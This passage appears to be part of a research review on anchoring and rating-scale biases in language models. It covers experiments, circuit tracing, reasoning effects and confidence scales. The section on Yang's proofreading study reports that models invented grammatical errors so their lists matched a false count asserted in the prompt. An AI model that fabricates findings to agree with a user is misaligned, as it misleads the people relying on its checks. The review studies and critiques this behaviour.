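A fixed list also excludes answers that a model might otherwise give. Owusu and Feldman note that their distances depend on which candidates they offer and how closely those are spaced, and that the results may not apply to answers the model writes freely.

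### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested anchoring with written answers, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Some questions were about real quantities from general knowledge, and others about invented commodities, whose values the model could not have learned. Bose ran both kinds with and without telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. Some prompts also gave the model a character, described in one sentence as agreeable or sceptical. Each combination had 150 to 160 usable answers.

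For the known facts, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of label and character. For the invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model gave answers close to the anchor. Bose gives a figure of about 0.49 for people. Naming the bias did not prevent anchoring. With no character in the prompt, the label raised the index for invented quantities from 0.95 to 1.01.

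The median can be 0 even if the anchor affected almost half of the answers. It also does not show the 3 to 4% of answers about invented quantities in which the model was given an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Bose reports these answers separately because they would distort an average.

Returning the anchor for an invented quantity may be reasonable, because the only number in the prompt may be the best available guess if the model knows nothing else about the commodity. Bose considers this explanation as plausible as the claim that the model is biased.

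A standard rule for combining two uncertain sources helps to show when the reply works. Let $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ be the uncertainty in the model's own estimate and $\sigma_{\text{anchor}}$ the uncertainty in the anchor as a guide to the answer, both on the log scale. If the two sources have independent, normally distributed errors, the best combined answer is

$$\ln(\text{answer}) = w \ln(\text{anchor}) + (1 - w) \ln(\text{own estimate}), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{anchor}}^2}$$

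The anchoring index of someone who followed this rule would equal $w$. The index is 0 when they know the answer, because $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ is 0, and approaches 1 when they know nothing, because $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ is very large. If the anchor is as informative as their own knowledge, the index is 0.5. Bose's results for known and invented quantities are therefore close to the values of 0 and 1 that this sensible rule gives at its extremes.

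But the slot machine's number gives no information about Gandhi's age, so $\sigma_{\text{anchor}}$ is infinite and the rule gives $w = 0$, however little the model knows. The reply can justify using a number that might be informative, but not the shifts that Owusu and Feldman found. It covers the invented commodities only if the prompt gives some reason to connect the anchor with the value.

The comparison with people is also uneven. People in anchoring experiments often have partial knowledge of the quantities, but Bose's questions don't test this case. Bose notes that only questions with several levels of familiarity could distinguish bias from sensible use of the one number available. According to the rule above, the index should rise smoothly from 0 towards 1 as familiarity falls. If it jumped from 0 to 1, the model might always be either recalling an answer or copying the anchor.

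Bose says that knowing the answer prevents anchoring, but the known facts in the test differed from the invented quantities in certainty as well as accuracy. Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that certainty, rather than accuracy, prevents anchoring. Questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly would help distinguish between these explanations, but Bose tested only one model and included no such questions.

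### The same number labelled random or reliable

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) kept the anchors the same and changed only their source. In one version of each question, the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower. In the other version, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". A model that uses information sensibly should ignore the number in the first version but may use it in the second.

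The experiment had 50 factual questions, with anchors at 1.5 times the truth and the truth divided by 1.5, as in the river example. Jhang ran it in October and November 2026 on five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Before the main experiment, ten other questions served to estimate how many of the answers each model already knew. The results for single written answers, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

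| Model | Answers known in the trial | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
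| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Numbers labelled random had little or no effect on the commercial models. Of these models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had an interval that excluded 0, and its index of 0.03 is well below the 0.10 that Jhang set as the smallest effect worth attention. The same numbers had a large effect on gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when they were described as coming from a reliable source. These two models evidently responded to the description of the source and did not simply repeat numbers from the prompt.

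Most of these results are descriptive. Jhang kept formal tests of the random-number index only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, because the trial had shown that gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini already knew too many of the answers. Neither test found an effect. For Claude, the interval makes an average index much above 0.1 unlikely. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval is so wide that it is compatible with both no anchoring and almost complete copying.

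### Why the small models' results are so uncertain

The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are wide because large errors can outweigh the effect of the anchors. When Jhang gave Qwen3-8B no anchor, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.2, almost as large as the ratio between the two anchors. If the answers to one question differed by a factor of 1,000, that question would have an index of 8.5 and raise the average over all 50 questions by 0.17. The 0.95 for Qwen3-8B is therefore not good evidence that it copies random numbers.

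Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates in one reply and averaged them. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20, but neither change was clearly different from zero. The averaged estimates gave clearer results for the reliable source, with an index of 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and 0.28 for gpt-oss-120b, and both intervals excluded 0. These models also seem to use numbers labelled reliable, though their single answers were too noisy to show it.

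### How much weight should a reliable number get?

The numbers from the "reliable" source were always wrong by a factor of 1.5. Jhang points out that a model that knows the true value may rightly ignore them, so a higher index in this condition does not mean a better answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's near-zero result at high effort could mean that the model relied on what it already knew.

For gpt-6.1-sol, an index of 0.43 looks high if it could answer 80% of the questions correctly. Even if it had fully adopted the reliable number for the other 20%, the average would have been only 0.2. However, the main questions may have been harder than the trial questions. Jhang split the main questions into halves by how far apart the model's five unanchored estimates were. The average error was about 3% for the half with the closest estimates and about 50% for the other half. A model that kept its own answers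 for one half and adopted the reliable number for the other would have an index of 0.5, close to the 0.43 Jhang found. Calculating the index separately for each half would show whether this happened.

Jhang's results do not necessarily conflict with those of Owusu and Feldman, whose models shifted after a number that was just as clearly random. Jhang's commercial models are newer and could already answer most of the questions correctly. Jhang's index also measures changes in the written answer, while Owusu and Feldman measure changes in probability, so a small index is compatible with a substantial change in the answer distribution. If an anchor lowers the probability of a model's most likely answer from 0.90 to 0.70, Owusu and Feldman would record a shift of 0.20. That answer would still be by far the most likely, so in most cases the written number would not change and Jhang's index would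 be 0.

Telling a model that a number is random may also make the number unusually easy to ignore. Irrelevant numbers in everyday prompts, such as an invoice number or last year's budget, are not labeled as irrelevant.

### A false number of errors in the prompt

Users can also give a model a wrong number and present it as fact. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested this with proofreading. Six models were asked to list the grammatical errors in four-sentence passages and give the total for each. The 123 passages came from essays by learners of English, and a human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. Some prompts gave no number. Others claimed that the passage contained "exactly" a given number of errors, which was either the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer.

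The high and low claims differ by four errors. Dividing the change in the reported count by four therefore gives an anchoring index on the ordinary scale:

| Model | Reported minus marked errors, no number given | Change from low to high claim | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.28 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
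| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93 to 100% of their replies. GPT-5.4 normally reported about seven more errors than the annotator had marked, but when the prompt claimed two more than the annotator's count, it reported exactly that number for every passage. Although the claim was too high, it lowered GPT-5.4's count by more than five errors on average.

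The models changed their lists of errors to match the number in the prompt. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when given no number. When told there were six errors, it listed that one again and added five false ones. Four were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was an article before the word "depression". In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when given no number but only two when told there were two.

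The claimed number of errors barely affected how many the Gemini models reported, but they reported too few in every condition. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed two errors in a passage with three when the prompt claimed five. Yang could not tell whether the models resisted the claimed number or just tended to list few errors.

Giving the models the correct number improved their counts much more than their proofreading. In a version with 83 passages, the models also had to write out the corrected text. The correct number raised their average score for the total by 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for the corrections by only 0.04. A test that compares only totals would therefore greatly overstate how much the models had improved.

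Yang does not claim that this is the same process as anchoring in people. The prompt asserts the number as a fact, so a model may repeat it because it is following the user or imitating the prompt. In that respect, the number is more like one from Jhang's reliable source than one from the slot machine. Using the same passages with a number from a slot machine would help separate deference to the user from the effect of seeing a number. The experiment also does not show how far the models would follow a more extreme claim, because the false numbers were all within two of the annotator's count.

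The passage was in the prompt, so the models could check the user's count against it. Their answers therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the number was the only information available. A user's count could be a reason to look again for missed errors, but it can't justify listing spaces that are not in the text.

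## Where an anchor acts in the network and whether reasoning removes it

When a slot machine's number changes a model's answer, information about that number must travel from its place in the prompt to where the model writes its answer. Researchers can trace this route in open models by swapping internal signals between two runs of the network.

### Swapping signals between two runs

The basic method is activation patching. Suppose the right answer to a question is 27 days, and the prompt begins with a slot machine that stopped on 49. A control prompt has the same sentence with a string of X's in place of the number. The researcher then takes three steps:

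1. Run the control prompt and store the output of every component in the network.
2. Run the anchored prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the anchored prompt again, swap in one component's output from the control run, and see how far the answer moves back.

If the model prefers 27 to 49 by 3 points after the control prompt and by 1 point after the anchored one, the anchor has reduced the preference by 2 points. A swap that raises the preference from 1 point to 2 reverses half of that reduction, so the swapped component carries about half of the anchor's effect.

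The components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. A network has too many edges to test each with its own run. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every edge from

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{anchor}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the signal on the edge and $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the anchor. An edge scores highly if the anchor changes its signal and if a change in that signal would move the answer. The slope $\partial m / \partial a$ is exact only for tiny changes, so a refined version, known as integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two prompts.

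### From the slot machine to the answer

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied these methods to 100 factual questions. Each had nine answer options, which included the right value and both anchors, and the model replied with a letter. The researchers shuffled the options to cancel any preference for particular letters. They define the preference as

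$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

where a logit is the network's raw score for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A fall of 1 in $m$ divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor by about 2.7. The table gives results for low and high anchors, compared with the control prompts:

| Model | Change in m, low / high | Total variation distance, low / high | Mean answer moved towards anchor, low / high |
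|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 98% / 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 92% / 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.20 / 0.26 | 98% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 75% / 82% |

In both families, the anchors changed the tuned checkpoint's probabilities more than the base checkpoint's, but they moved the tuned checkpoint's mean answer in the expected direction less often. Some of the larger change in $m$ may come only from larger logits. If tuning doubled every logit, it would double the change in $m$ without changing the order of the options.

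The effect also depended on the number of options. The tuned Qwen model's mean answer moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, high anchors lowered its mean answer by an average of 42% of the range. The circuits that Owusu and colleagues found in the nine-option task may therefore not apply to other formats.

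To test a circuit, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept the signals on the highest-ranked edges and replaced all the others with signals from the anchored run. Recovery is the share of the lost preference that the kept edges restore:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{kept edges}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

The best edge method had an average recovery of 0.92 to 0.97 across circuits of every size, from no edges to all of them, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for methods that rank whole components.

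These averages make the circuits look more compact than they are, because half of each average comes from circuits that keep more than half of the edges. Randomly chosen edges score about 0.25 on average, though they recover nothing when the circuit keeps 5% of the edges. For the tuned Llama model with low anchors, the average is 0.92, but the top 5% of edges recover only 0.41.

### Low and high anchors, base and tuned checkpoints

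Within each model, low and high anchors acted in almost the same layers. Their layer profiles correlated above 0.99, and they shared about two thirds of their top 5% of edges, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The important edges started mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

The similarity between low and high anchors is unsurprising because the two prompts differ only in their digits. Both comparisons include any effect of having a number in that sentence instead of X's. As in Owusu and Feldman's experiment, the anchor is also always one of the options, so a circuit that only matched the number in the sentence to the identical option would produce the same results. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that $m$ measures only the competition between two options.

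They also tested whether a circuit found in one checkpoint works in the other. The table shows recovery with 5% of the edges. Values above 1 mean the circuit restored more than the anchor had taken away.

| Tested on | Own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
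| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the broad location of the effect but changes which edges matter most. The low-anchor results for base Qwen and both Llama checkpoints support this. However, the edge rankings look noisy at this circuit size. For the tuned Llama model, the high-anchor circuit worked twice as well on low anchors as the model's own low-anchor circuit did. Ranking errors may therefore explain some of the poor transfer between checkpoints. The poor transfer mostly disappeared with larger circuits, and the average transfer scores over all sizes were at least 0.90.

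### Is anchoring confined to the early layers?

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) had earlier concluded in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers. They traced ten questions in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. In most of them, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor.

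Researchers added noise to the tokens for the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored the original signal for one token at one layer and measured how much closer this brought the output to the undisturbed prompt's output. Restoring the anchor's tokens helped only before the middle layers, and usually no more than restoring the subject of the question did.

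This agrees with the circuit study, which found an early profile in the same Llama model. Huang and colleagues did not trace Qwen, so the studies conflict only if the claim extends to all models. Their method also tests something different, because restoring the anchor's own tokens has little effect once attention has copied the anchor's information to later positions in the text. An early result may therefore show when the information leaves the anchor's position, even if that information changes the answer several layers later. Their measure also records any change in the output, including changes that do not move the answer towards the anchor.

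In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) divided each prompt into four fields, one of which was the anchor, and ran all 16 combinations of fields without examining the network's internals. He tested six small models without instruction tuning on ten versions of questions about the share of United Nations countries that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. The higher anchor raised the mean answer in 58 of the 60 model-question pairs, which is more evidence that anchoring does not require post-training.

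For each answer $y$ from 0% to 100%, he calculated the anchor's contribution as

$$\beta(y) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[\log P(y \mid S \text{ and anchor}) - \log P(y \mid S)\right]$$

where $S$ runs over the eight combinations of the other three fields. He averaged this over the 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. For GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the mean answer in all ten versions, yet its average contribution was lower in eight.

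The two measures can disagree because the average does not measure whether the anchor shifts answers up or down. If an anchor doubled the probability of every percentage, its average contribution would rise by 0.69, but the mean answer would stay the same. Valencia-Clavijo says his results do not identify an internal mechanism, so they neither support nor contradict the claim about early layers.

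Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed "Rate this image as X/10" on 700 street photographs, with six values of X, and asked six models that accept images to score each picture's visual appeal. The printed number shifted the average score by between 0.6 and 2.4 points, depending on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the printed number whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The printed text is an instruction, so the models may simply have been obeying it. The effect was usually weaker when the text presented the number as another person's rating.

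In the five models whose hidden states Shalankin could read, a linear classifier could identify the printed number with more than 95% accuracy by layer 12 at the latest. The layers that best predicted a model's own score for a clean picture were later, between 16 and 34. Shalankin calls his results a causal account, but he intervened experimentally only on the picture. The classifiers show where the number is readable, which may be many layers before it influences the score.

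The differences in method explain most of the apparent disagreement about depth, but not the contrast between Llama and Qwen, which Owusu and colleagues found using the same method and questions for both models.

### Do reasoning models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues also compared 11 models on 100 questions from their SynAnchors collection. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as one giving the number of notifications on a phone. The researchers asked each question about 100 times per condition and counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was statistically significant and large enough. For the first 60, the anchoring index had to exceed 0.4. For the other 40, answers with and without the anchor had to differ by more than 20% on average.

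By this count, the two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored on 22% and 25% of questions. The other nine models ranged from 27% for GPT-4o to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ by only about two questions. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and training, because the study didn't include DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, or Qwen3 with thinking switched off.

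Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made those comparisons. He tested six cognitive biases with 30 short management scenarios, five of them on anchoring. The models chose an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale, and he scored anchoring as

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\text{mean choice with anchor} - \text{mean choice without}}{n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means movement towards the anchor. He paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. He also requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens.

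The limits did not work as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 to 620 tokens on average, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

The average anchoring score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. It did not fall reliably as the models reasoned more. Reasoning models were also not reliably less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, although that test pooled all six biases. With only five anchoring scenarios, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from reasoning. Among the seven models, anchoring was weakest in the reasoning version of Qwen3 (0.11) and strongest in the non-reasoning version of Claude (0.20).

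### What could explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from the kinds of questions asked. Many SynAnchors questions have a factual answer that a model can work out, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. Owusu and Feldman found that certainty goes with resistance to anchors, so if reasoning makes the model more certain of an answer, the anchor should matter less. A management judgement usually has no factual answer to work out, so longer reasoning may leave the model as unsure as before.

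The scoring may also exaggerate the benefit in SynAnchors. If the index fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on every question, the share of anchored questions would drop from 100% to 0%. Huang and colleagues also ignore the direction of a shift. A model that answered 100 or 150 at random, whatever the prompt contained, would give paired answers that differ by 21% on average, enough to pass the size threshold. The significance test would usually exclude such a question, but a very small real shift would then be enough for it to count as anchored. If reasoning made answers more consistent, the share could fall even though the anchor's pull stayed the same. Kraishan's score avoids these problems because it keeps the direction and has no threshold. Running DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on both sets of questions, with the same signed index, would show whether the questions or the scoring matter more.

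The content of a model's reasoning gives only indirect evidence about whether reasoning removes an anchor. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it was not anchored, and suggest that other information had diluted the anchor. But the model could also mention an anchor less, and be less influenced by it, because the anchor seemed irrelevant from the start. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in measuring how models' values bias their estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with lower bias on eight of nine estimation questions. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values opposed, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

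Prompting for reasoning did not remove the effect in images either. Three of Shalankin's models were also told to analyse the picture step by step, and their scores still followed the printed number.

### Remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two tuned models. The table gives the share of questions that still counted as anchored:

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
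| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Ask it to set its own criteria, then answer again | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Setting criteria first helped Llama most, but it helped only on questions that asked for a comparison with the anchor. On those questions, the share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. With irrelevant numbers, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. The prompt also told the model to consider how it would answer without a reference value, so the gains may come from that warning as much as from the extra reasoning. Simply asking both models to rethink made their overall results worse.

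Background knowledge may have done harm because it can add another number. For example, the text added to a question about plastic packaging thrown away by British homes included the number of households.

Kraishan tested a simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average anchoring score fell by 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect and less than a fifth of a step on an 11-point scale. It fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). He contrasts this with longer reasoning, which had no reliable benefit, but his test of reasoning length might well have missed a benefit as small as 0.015.

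It is also possible to change the hidden states directly. *CogBias* (2026) subtracts a multiple of a vector $v$, the average difference between hidden states under contrasting prompts, from the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

This lowered bias scores in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for broad families of cognitive bias. Its effect on anchoring would need a separate measurement. Owusu and colleagues found uneven transfer, which is a reason to repeat that measurement after any further post-training.

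## One judgement asked on several rating scales

A prompt that asks for a rating contains at least two numbers, the ends of the scale. The model needs these numbers, unlike the slot machine's, but they should affect only how it writes its judgement. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer should write 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, 19 on a scale from 0 to 20 and 98 on a scale from 60 to 100. If $q$ is the judgement as a share of the scale, the rating on a scale from $l$ to $u$ should be

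$$c = l + q(u - l)$$

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule by having them answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. The lowest number on each scale meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. Six models answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all with greedy decoding. The study used Llama 3 8B only in the comparison of scales that start at 0.

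### A few ratings out of 101

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used between 15 and 28 different numbers:

| Model | Commonest rating | Its share | Share of the three commonest | Different ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
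| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

A model that answers most questions correctly should usually be confident, so ratings concentrated near the top aren't wrong in themselves. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions it rated as absolutely certain. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of all ratings. In the two open models that Dai and Wang examined more closely, multiples of five also held more than 90% of the probability before decoding, so greedy decoding explains little of this clustering.

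The heaping weakened on other scales but did not disappear. On the general-knowledge questions, the share of multiples of five fell from 94% on the 0–100 scale to 61% on the 0–20 scale for GPT-5.2, and from 89% to 57% for Llama 4 Maverick. Uniform random choice would give 21% on the 0–100 scale and 24% on the 0–20 scale. The 0–20 figures are hard to interpret because a model that is certain would naturally answer 20, which is also a multiple of five.

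Irregular scales are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 73, a model that is 95% sure should write 69, but multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the ratings. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68%, although only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings on that scale were well outside the permitted range.

### The scale that best separated right answers from wrong ones

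Dai and Wang judged each scale by how well its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They chose a cut-off, counted the share of right answers rated above it, $H$, and the share of wrong answers rated above it, $F$, and calculated

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, the result is about 1.1. They then divided it by $d'$, a measure meant to adjust for the difficulty of the task. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that the ratings use all the information available:

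| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
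| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.76 for the 0–100 scale. Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every score substantially.

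The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale (about 12 points) but 7.2% of the 60–100 scale (about 3 points), because the ratings moved closer to the top. If GPT-5.2 had given the same numbers on both scales, they would have covered 31% of the 60–100 scale. If it had rescaled the same judgements to fit the new range, they would have covered 12.4%. Like the other models, it neither kept its old numbers nor rescaled them.

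The cut-off, which Dai and Wang set at 90% or 95% of the way up each scale, may explain part of the ranking. Ratings of 91 to 100 are above the 90% mark on the 0–100 scale, but only a 10 is above it on the 0–10 scale. If a model wrote 95 on both the 0–100 and the 60–100 scale, its rating would be above the mark on the first but below it on the second, where the mark is 96. The scores could therefore change between scales even if the ratings contained the same information.

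Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dai and Wang report that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one in 79% of random pairs, with ties counted as half. But the model gave a rating of 100 on about two thirds of the questions, including many it got wrong. Given the accuracies they list, the 79% figure can't exceed 64% on any of the three sets of questions, even if the lower ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The evidence for a 0–20 scale is therefore weaker than the consistent pattern in the table suggests.

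Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often such numbers appear in pretraining text. That could explain the preference, but they tested no base checkpoints, so post-training could equally have produced or strengthened it.

### The same five grades with different labels

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the number of grades fixed and changed only their labels. Models graded the coherence of 1,600 summaries of news articles on a five-point scale, which ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. A judge that follows the rule above should rank the summaries identically each time. The rank correlations with human grades were:

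| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

No labelling was best for all three. On the 2–6 scale, Llama 3.1 8B mostly wrote 4 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly wrote 2, the worst grade. Qwen2.5-7B also favoured 2 on the 0–4 scale, where 2 is the middle grade, so it seems to have preferred the digit regardless of the grade it stood for.

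The count of 2s may be too high, because Fujinuma recorded any unreadable reply as the lowest grade, which is 2 on the 2–6 scale. That rule can't explain the preference on the 0–4 scale, which appears in the model's raw scores for the first token of its reply.

As with confidence and coherence, any number a model states on a scale depends partly on its judgement and partly on which labels it tends to write. Two ratings on differently labelled scales may therefore disagree even when they reflect the same judgement, and converting one scale into the other with the formula will not correct this.

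### When a narrow range is the right answer

Range compression differs from a preference for certain labels, and it has its own measure. Researchers fit a line to the stated and true values of many items:

$$\text{stated} = a + b \times \text{true}$$

A slope $b$ of 1 means that the stated numbers rise as fast as the true ones. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the stated numbers are compressed, so they are too high when the true number is below $a / (1 - b)$ and too low when it is above. For quantities that span many powers of ten, researchers fit the line to logarithms.

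A slope below 1 can be correct. Suppose essays get an average mark of 50, and a quick reading of one essay suggests 90. The rule that sets the right weight for an informative anchor also applies here, with the average mark in place of the anchor. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses this rule to model estimates that combine evidence with a prior mean, the best guess before seeing the evidence. If the errors in quick readings are spread as widely as the marks, the reading and the average get equal weight, and the best estimate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. For an essay whose quick reading suggests 10, it is 30. A marker who follows the rule has a slope of 0.5 and still makes the smallest possible squared error, because a reading of 90 is more often too high than too low.

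If shrinkage is correct, a line fitted to predict true values from stated ones, rather than the reverse, has a slope of 1. In the example, essays with a stated mark of 70 have an average true mark of 70. A slope above 1 means the marker compressed the marks too much, and stretching the stated marks would make them more accurate.

Comparing the stated number with the mean of the model's answer distribution can also show whether decoding has distorted it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 50 and 0.30 each to 80 and 90, the mean is 71, but greedy decoding writes 50. The 21-point gap comes from decoding, not sensible caution. When the stated number matches the mean, decoding has added no compression, but the distribution may still be centred in the wrong place. Detecting that requires true values, or an experiment that tests whether the estimates move further towards the prior mean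 when the evidence is made noisier.

### Slopes in estimates of very large and very small quantities

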